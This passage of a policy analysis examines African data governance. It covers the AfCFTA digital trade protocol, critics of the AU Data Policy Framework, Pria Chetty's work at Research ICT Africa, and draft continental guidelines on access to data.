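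Much therefore depends on the annex. *Africa is taking a giant leap in digital trade*, from Ethiopia's state news agency, ENA, says the annex is meant to ensure privacy, security and "compliance with local laws". If those laws require data to be stored in the country, that phrase could undo much of what Article 20 grants. Makumbirofa's *Trade, secrecy and loss*, a presentation to the African School on Internet Governance, criticised the protocol as incoherent on data flows, personal data and the disclosure of source code, and objected to the secrecy of the negotiations. The complaint about secrecy is fair. RIA's consultation on the framework lasted only four days, but the public could at least see a proposal.

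None of these rules appears to be in force. Heads of state adopted eight annexes in February 2025, including one on data transfers, but the protocol takes effect only 30 days after the 22nd state deposits its ratification. *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol* (Chitongo, 2026) reports that the Union's treaty register showed no date of entry into force and no list of ratifications in early December 2026. *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AfCFTA was still looking to Ghana and Kenya to help secure the first ratifications of its key protocols. The digital protocol is probably one of these.

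States then have five years to bring their laws into line with the protocol. If the 22nd ratification had arrived in December 2026, the deadline would fall in January 2032. The Union wants its single digital market by 2030, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AU Advances Continental Data Governance Frameworks to Accelerate Digital Single Market* (2025). Governments can act before the deadline, but the protocol does not require them to.

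### Two critics

Soon after the framework appeared, Kinfe Yilma, a law professor at Addis Ababa University, argued in *African Union's data policy framework and data protection in Africa* that it offered little to advance data protection at continental, regional or national level. Better international models already existed, so he thought states would probably ignore it, as they had ignored the Malabo Convention.

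Yilma's prediction was too pessimistic. Several governments have spent months writing policies around the framework, and the convention he compared it to eventually took effect. But donors supported all the national processes described above, so it is uncertain how many governments would have done this work without that support. Yilma's case is stronger on the substance, because an independent authority, minimum standards and a test of adequacy were all familiar from earlier instruments. Gillwald's point about building a data economy is a good defence of the framework as a whole, but it does not rebut his argument about data protection.

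Bitange Ndemo, Kenya's ambassador to the European Union, was blunter at the June 2025 forum. He wanted to abandon the African Union's data protection law, and said that nobody was implementing it and that it could not be implemented. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* (2025) indicates that he was talking about the Malabo Convention, not the framework, because he answered yes when the moderator asked whether he meant the convention. The forum's own captions omit that exchange.

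If the remark was about the convention, "nobody" goes too far, because Kenya's own rules on transfers rely on it. If it was about the framework, it became harder to defend nine days later, when The Gambia validated its policy. Yet Mpho Moyo, who co-led RIA's work in The Gambia, agreed with much of the underlying complaint, saying that Africa has many excellent policies but too little money and capacity to implement them.

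Ndemo also argued that governments had regulated data before showing people what it could do for them. He said Kenya had laid cables and taught digital skills but had not gone to villages to show farmers how to use data to decide how much fertiliser to apply. He has a point, since people are more likely to support rules for something they value. But delaying regulation also carries risks, as in Namibia, which has gathered biometric data for two decades without a data protection law. If that data leaks, nobody can easily take it back.

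### Chetty's diagnosis

Chetty spoke on the same panel on 24 June 2025, a week before she took over RIA. She appears in the transcript as "Participant 1", but the moderator, Anriette Esterhuysen, introduced her as RIA's incoming director and called her "Priya" when asking what governments were struggling with most.

She began with problems that other speakers had raised and that RIA also saw in its work. Laws were fragmented, which she called a global problem made worse by changing definitions of data. She thought it somewhat unfair to expect policy to keep up with innovation. Enforcement and regulatory oversight were weak, and government departments, including those for science and statistics, needed to work together more coherently. To change, institutions needed money and politicians committed to seeing the change through. Inequality underlay all these problems, because people without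 digital skills or an understanding of data could not share in the benefits.

Chetty then turned to mandates, the legal powers and duties of each public body. RIA looks at whether consumer protection regulators, information regulators, ministries and standards bodies have enough authority for the roles that a data policy gives them. She said their mandates often have to be changed or expanded, because rules lack legitimacy when they come from a body without the proper authority. Kojo Boakye, who runs public policy for Africa at Meta, said that in some countries he deals with a new agency, an established regulator and a digital development body, each of which believes it is in charge. Meta has an interest in lighter regulation, but his complaint is plausible, and The Gambia's two ministries had a similar problem.

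Expanding mandates is riskier than Chetty's brief remarks suggested. She and Alkalay had reported a conflict of interest involving Namibia's communications regulator, and the same conflict could arise wherever a government gives new powers to an existing body. Chetty did not say how to choose between expanding a mandate and creating a new authority, and she gave no country examples.

Her main criticism was that policymakers paid too little attention to users. On AI, data governance and digital public infrastructure (shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange), she asked whether anyone had considered what people wanted and how unequal their starting points were. She thought laws and institutions should together build people's ability to take part and benefit from data. When Esterhuysen asked whether they were not doing enough of this, Chetty replied that they were not doing it,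 and she challenged the panel to ask whether its own discussion emphasised users enough.

She also said that RIA first studies a country's politics, economy and infrastructure, then the rights that people already have, such as privacy and access to information. It also looks for anything in the law that could support a right to meaningful internet access or to a share of the benefits from data. It had recently concentrated on getting public bodies to release more information without waiting for requests. She called the framework, which RIA had helped to write, world-class and said that people elsewhere were consulting it as a novel approach, but she gave no examples.

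In her closing minute, Chetty said that countries still needed support with their national frameworks, including the details of how institutions develop. She wanted standards that reflected the needs of civil society and welcomed a coalition working on access to data. For enforcement, she proposed better complaint procedures at the regulators and closer cooperation between them, especially between competition and information regulators.

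Suppose a dominant mobile payments company makes customers hand over their contact lists before they can open an account. A competition regulator can examine whether the company is abusing its market power, and an information regulator can examine whether the consent is real. If the regulators don't talk to each other, each may leave the case to the other. They can cooperate without a new institution, and a working complaints desk would give users a direct way to start a case. Both reforms are sensible for poor countries because they are relatively cheap.

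They still depend on funding for investigators and on a government willing to let them act, and Chetty proposed no specific way to secure either. The European programme behind most of the national policies was due to end thirteen months after she spoke.

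## Chetty's programme as director, 2025–2026

Much of Chetty's work concerns access to data, meaning the ability of researchers, journalists, firms and citizens to obtain and use data that governments or companies hold. A country needs both access laws and data protection laws, but the two can conflict over the same file because access laws make the holder release information.

### Government data in South Africa

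Chetty wrote her University of Cape Town doctorate, *Advancing Access to Government Data in a Data for Good Age through PAIA Reform*, on South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000 (PAIA). She examined how the act could give people responsible access to government data for uses in the public interest, with legal, institutional and governance safeguards for rights. Her Research ICT Africa biography gives no date for the doctorate, so it may predate her appointment.

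PAIA lets anyone request a record from a public body, which normally has 30 days to answer. It also covers private bodies when someone needs a record to exercise or protect a right. Such requests suit a person who wants a particular contract or inspection report. But a researcher following medicine shortages at every public clinic would have to keep applying, because the figures change weekly, and a shortage might be over before she got an answer. She would need continuing access to the whole dataset, with notes on how each clinic counted its stock.

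Publishing medicine stocks harms nobody, but publishing patient records can. Deleting the names from a clinic's HIV data does not make the patients anonymous if the file still shows age, village and dates of treatment, because a neighbour could recognise the only 70-year-old man on the list. Restricting access to uses in the public interest reduces this risk, but then someone has to judge each request, often an official in the body that holds the data. That official could ask a journalist investigating the clinic to explain why he wants the records.

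A separate problem is that South African public bodies have implemented PAIA partially and inconsistently. Most leave it to legal departments that do not know which records exist or where to find them. The same departments would handle requests under a new right to datasets, so changing the act would achieve little unless public bodies also listed the data they hold and hired people who understand it.

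### Guidelines for the continent

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the continent's human rights charter and is separate from the African Union Commission, took up the same subject in November 2024 in Resolution 620, its *Resolution on Promoting and Harnessing Data Access*. The resolution urged states to make data public by default if it is held by public institutions or publicly funded bodies, or by private companies where there is an overriding public interest. It also told the commission's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression and access to information, Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, to consult widely and develop standards.

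RIA's biography credits Chetty with leading the development of the resulting guidelines, but Media Rights Agenda's *African Alliance on Data Access Presents Draft Guidelines to Special Rapporteur* does not mention her. It describes the draft as the work of a coalition, the African Alliance on Access to Data, under Topsy-Sonoo's leadership. Digital Watch lists Guy Berger as the coalition's convener. The coalition handed over its fourth version in February 2026 after 15 months of work, so the work must have started while Gillwald still ran RIA. Topsy-Sonoo then said she would use that version to produce her own. Chetty may well have led much of the drafting, but no particular clause can safely be attributed to her.

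Research ICT Africa (RIA) convened a workshop in Johannesburg in September 2025 with the coalition, UNESCO and others, according to its *Advancing the development of Data Access Guidelines through Resolution 620* (2025). Participants wanted to balance privacy against the right to information and to strengthen the institutions responsible for both.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights published the draft for comment in April 2026. The French version is *Lignes directrices africaines sur la promotion et l'exploitation de l'accès aux données* (2026). The guidelines would not be binding, but the commission presents them as an authoritative interpretation of the charter's rights to information and development. A judge could use them to interpret the charter, which gives them somewhat more weight than ordinary policy advice.

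Under the draft, governments would put both the Malabo Convention and the AU Data Policy Framework into national law. Public bodies would publish catalogues of their datasets and release important ones, such as budgets and procurement, without waiting for a request. When someone did have to ask, these rules would apply:

- The person would not have to give a reason, unless the law required one for particular kinds of sensitive data.
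- The holder would answer a standard request within 30 days, with a limited extension where circumstances justified it.
- Any fee would cover only copying and delivery, and data of significant public interest would be free.
- A refusal would have to be in writing and name the exception, the harm that disclosure would cause and the public interest considerations.
- The person could take a refusal to an independent body and then to court.

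A private company that runs a public service, such as a town's water supply, would have similar duties for that part of its business. People could also request data from other companies if the data might help them exercise or protect a right. PAIA sets a higher threshold, requiring that the person need the record. Governments could obtain company data in cases such as a proven health crisis, but only where necessary and proportionate, and under independent or judicial control. Public bodies could not give a company exclusive access to data in a way that undermined fair competition.

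At a meeting on the draft in Pretoria, Zoe Titus of Namibia's NMT Media Foundation gave an example of why company data matters. She said private firms in South Africa had presented population and employment figures very different from the official ones without revealing the data behind them. Ashwell Jennecker, a senior official in South Africa's statistics service, replied that people need to know how such conclusions were reached, and that private data could improve official statistics.

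The privacy objection is strongest against the clause on overriding public interest. In the French text, duties to disclose "devraient être absolues" (should be absolute) where access serves such an interest, for instance in health, elections or the fight against gender-based violence. An absolute duty would require the disclosure of a domestic violence file even if it would lead an abuser to the woman who reported him. Elsewhere the draft treats access and data protection as complementary duties, neither to be pursued at the other's expense, and includes a separate part on exemptions and safeguards. The drafters may therefore have meant something weaker, but an official or a judge would have to guess. The human rights commission should replace "absolues" before it adopts the text.

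The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA, 2026), a press freedom group, welcomed the draft but asked for published impact assessments before large data projects begin. It also wanted the guidelines to state who is liable when a third party misuses data. Otherwise, if a hospital gave records to a university and the university's contractor leaked them, each could blame the others.

The draft would also give regulators a lot to do. It calls for a public institution with the legal powers, skills and money to supervise data governance and provide remedies, perhaps an information commission, a data protection authority or a hybrid of the two. A hybrid can weigh privacy and access in one decision and costs less than two separate bodies, but it would face complaints from both the people who want data and the people described in it. Several African countries with data protection laws still have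 no working authority, and the 30-day limit would have little effect there. Starting with catalogues and the routine publication of harmless data would be more realistic, since putting data online leaves fewer requests to process.

The draft's provision on storage is also weak. It asks states to prioritise storing open public data in national or regional data centres to promote sovereignty. As a means of control, local storage makes least sense for open data, because anyone may copy it and take the copy abroad. It could still keep the data available if a foreign supplier withdrew. MISA asked for clearer guidance on localisation and on access to African data held outside the continent.

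RIA had expected a final draft of the guidelines on access to data by the end of 2025, but Topsy-Sonoo, in *Intersession Report* (2026), was still inviting comments in May 2026, with a deadline of 14 July. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights opened a session three days later. According to its *Final Communiqué* (2026), it reviewed two other sets of draft guidelines from her mandate, on information integrity and on public interest content, but the communiqué does not list the one on access to data. The commission's next session ended in Dakar on 21 October, as APAnews' *African Human Rights Commission Session ends in Dakar* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether the commission adopted the data access guidelines there, so it is safest to treat them as a draft.

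### Preparing rules for an uncertain future

Chetty's paper *Anticipating the Future, Shaping the Present: A Foresight Approach for African Data Governance*, published in the Foresight for Development series, is about how governments could make data rules that last. It seems to have grown out of an abstract with a different title, summarised in Research ICT Africa's *Pria Chetty selected for Africa Foresight Network initiative*. In the abstract, she proposed using scenario planning and regulatory sandboxes to make data governance more inclusive and better prepared for change.

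In scenario planning, officials describe several plausible futures and test a proposed rule against each. A health ministry considering a local storage law might imagine that its foreign cloud supplier withdraws, that neighbouring countries agree to share a data centre, or that storage abroad becomes much cheaper. A strict law would help in the first future and be an obstacle in the other two, while a rule requiring only a backup copy at home might be tolerable in all three. The ministry needs to include unwelcome futures, though it does not have to predict which one will happen. If officials or donors choose only futures that suit their existing plans, the exercise will confirm what they already wanted to do.

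A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a limited time. For example, a lender might want to use mobile payment records to decide which farmers get credit. The regulator might allow a six-month trial with 2,000 volunteers, require the lender to delete their data afterwards, and check whether it refuses women more often than men with similar incomes. The regulator could then change the general rule, approve the product with conditions, or stop it.

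A sandbox takes more supervision than an ordinary licence. An authority that cannot keep up with complaints would have to move staff to a trial that mainly benefits one company, and the volunteers would bear the risk of a leak or a wrongful refusal. The company might also advertise its place in the trial as official approval. Scenario planning costs less and suits weak institutions better. Sandboxes make sense where the authority already works and can end a trial that goes wrong.

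### Cooperation with India

In February 2026 Chetty and her RIA colleague Scott Timcke published a five-page brief on digital cooperation between Africa and India in *The Africa–India Blueprint for Growth*, a collection edited by Gopaul and Vaidyanathan (2026). Chetty and Timcke argue that good data governance makes digital public infrastructure trustworthy, that this infrastructure supports AI suited to local needs, and that the three together increase digital trade. For example, in a country with reliable digital identity, payments and data exchange, a local firm could use harvest data to build an advice service in farmers' own languages. Under common rules, it could also sell the service in neighbouring countries.

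Chetty and Timcke write that the framework and the Malabo Convention remain "largely undomesticated", meaning that most governments have not turned them into national law. They say the resulting patchwork leaves AI developers uncertain about the rules, and that a lack of local data and infrastructure makes African projects depend on foreign data. They are broadly right about the framework, but they overstate the problem by calling it a "governance vacuum", since most African countries now have a data protection law. Better rules would not by themselves produce local data, because someone still has to digitise paper records and collect text and speech in languages that have little of either online.

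Research ICT Africa's *Strengthening Africa–India digital partnerships* summarises the brief as noting the need to "domesticate and enforce" the framework. This is firmer than the brief itself, which describes the failure to domesticate the framework but makes four recommendations, none of which names it or asks anyone to enforce it. The framework is non-binding, so it cannot be enforced directly.

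On trade, they rely on the AfCFTA and cite an International Trade Centre estimate that stronger trade within Africa could create an additional $22 billion a year, particularly in agricultural products. They suggest digital tools such as precision farming could help. The estimate does not show how much of the gain depends on data rules. They also want Africa and India to draw on the AfCFTA when they coordinate trade, competition and AI industrial policy, so that systems built in one region work in the other. But the AfCFTA's digital trade protocol is apparently not yet in force, so it has no practical record to learn from, and Makumbirofa, whom they cite on it, is one of its critics.

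Their advice on sovereignty is more persuasive. Chetty and Timcke acknowledge that governments want localisation for privacy, security and economic development, but warn that strict rules would obstruct data flows between Africa and India. They recommend building technical skills, keeping regulators autonomous, and promoting competitive markets and ownership of infrastructure. Countries could also share systems and coordinate their standards. Their advice fits the framework's preference for free movement, but is hard to reconcile with the draft access guidelines, which prioritise domestic or regional storage. The main objection is still that a small state can enforce its orders more easily when the server is on its own territory.

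In their other two recommendations, Chetty and Timcke call for data governance frameworks that minimise data collection, set standards for use and include specific terms for AI. They also want data protection and competition authorities to work together, as Chetty had urged in June 2025, and to help develop responsible public repositories of AI models so that countries depend less on the largest cloud companies. The brief does not estimate the cost of a repository or propose a host. A repository needs computing power, maintenance and security checks, which regulators short of investigators are poorly placed to provide.

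India's digital identity system, Aadhaar, is the brief's main example of what public infrastructure can do. The two authors suggest that preferential access to data can help local innovators, and that India's experience could help African countries with financial inclusion and tax. They present this as a cheaper route than frontier AI, which they consider too expensive for Africa to enter during the boom. They also argue that the continent is too far behind to gain from a crash, but this is doubtful because a crash could make computing equipment cheaper for latecomers.

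Chetty had already heard serious criticism of the Indian model in June 2025, when she moderated a session at the Internet Governance Forum, recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #257 Data for Impact Equitable Sustainable DPI Data Governance* (2025). She opened it by warning against too much focus on technical efficiency and calling for fair outcomes, openness and assurances about data security. A participant then reported that India's digital health system had helped doctors share patient data, but that people with leprosy or disabilities struggled to enrol in Aadhaar. Some patients with HIV stayed out of the health system's digital service because of stigma.

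The brief mentions "appropriate safeguards" but does not discuss these cases. At a minimum, a government that adopts such a system should let people receive care without a digital identity and count the people it turns away.

At the same session, Payal Malik, an Indian competition economist, warned that private firms could use public infrastructure to gather data and build monopolies. She proposed contracts that oblige them to protect the public interest. Andrew Vennekotter of Amazon Web Services countered that prescriptive rules can be costly, with compliance reaching 40% of a product's value in some jurisdictions. Amazon has an interest in lighter rules, but the cost matters for the small African firms that Chetty wants to help, because they have fewer lawyers to do the work.

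Laveesh Bhandari, who wrote the chapter before theirs, was more cautious about pace. He noted that state capacity varies widely across Africa and recommended early pilots in countries where mobile phones are widespread and digital finance or identity systems work, such as Kenya, Ghana and Rwanda. This is a useful correction to the brief, which addresses African policymakers largely as one group.

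### Data rules as a check on AI

Chetty also sees data governance as a way to hold AI systems to account. In the brief, she and Timcke argue that developers who work with local data under clear rules can build models that better reflect African languages, norms and economies. They add that well-governed infrastructure can provide accountability that imported systems often lack.

Under the draft access guidelines, if a bank's automated system refused a woman a loan, she would have a right to meaningful information about the kinds of data it used, where they came from and the logic of the decision. If no human had been involved, she could contest the refusal and ask for a person to review it. States would also have to secure access to data for checking whether AI datasets are representative, accurate and free of bias, so a researcher might discover, for example, that the bank's system had been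 trained almost entirely on the records of men in cities.

Opening datasets in this way could expose the customers it is meant to protect, and a bank would object that it reveals trade secrets. Supervised access on the bank's premises would reduce both risks, and the draft's definition of access allows for it. Access is harder to secure if a foreign company trained the model, because a national regulator may not be able to obtain the data. The drafters therefore want African states to develop a common approach to multinational companies. Even full access would not always explain an individual decision, so the right to human review matters more to the woman at the bank.

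Chetty co-led the Just AI Framework of Inquiry, which RIA describes as an approach to AI governance grounded in equity, human rights and sustainability. RIA says she has promoted it in national, regional and global discussions. Topsy-Sonoo attended RIA's Just AI conference at the end of March 2026, two weeks before the draft guidelines came out, so the ideas were at least reaching someone with a mandate to write standards. The framework's three values can conflict. For example, a new data centre might give local developers affordable computing but also strain a town's electricity supply. Regulators need a way to decide such cases, which a commitment to justice does not provide by itself.

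She also has several international posts. According to RIA, she is a commissioner on the UN AI for Good Global Commission and co-chairs a policy working group of the MAP-AI initiative on infrastructure suited to local conditions. She sits on the Partnership on AI's labour and economy steering committee and has contributed to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These posts let her raise African concerns that others might overlook, but her RIA biography includes no example of a decision she changed. As the director of a think tank, she cannot commit a government to anything, so her influence depends on persuading people who can.
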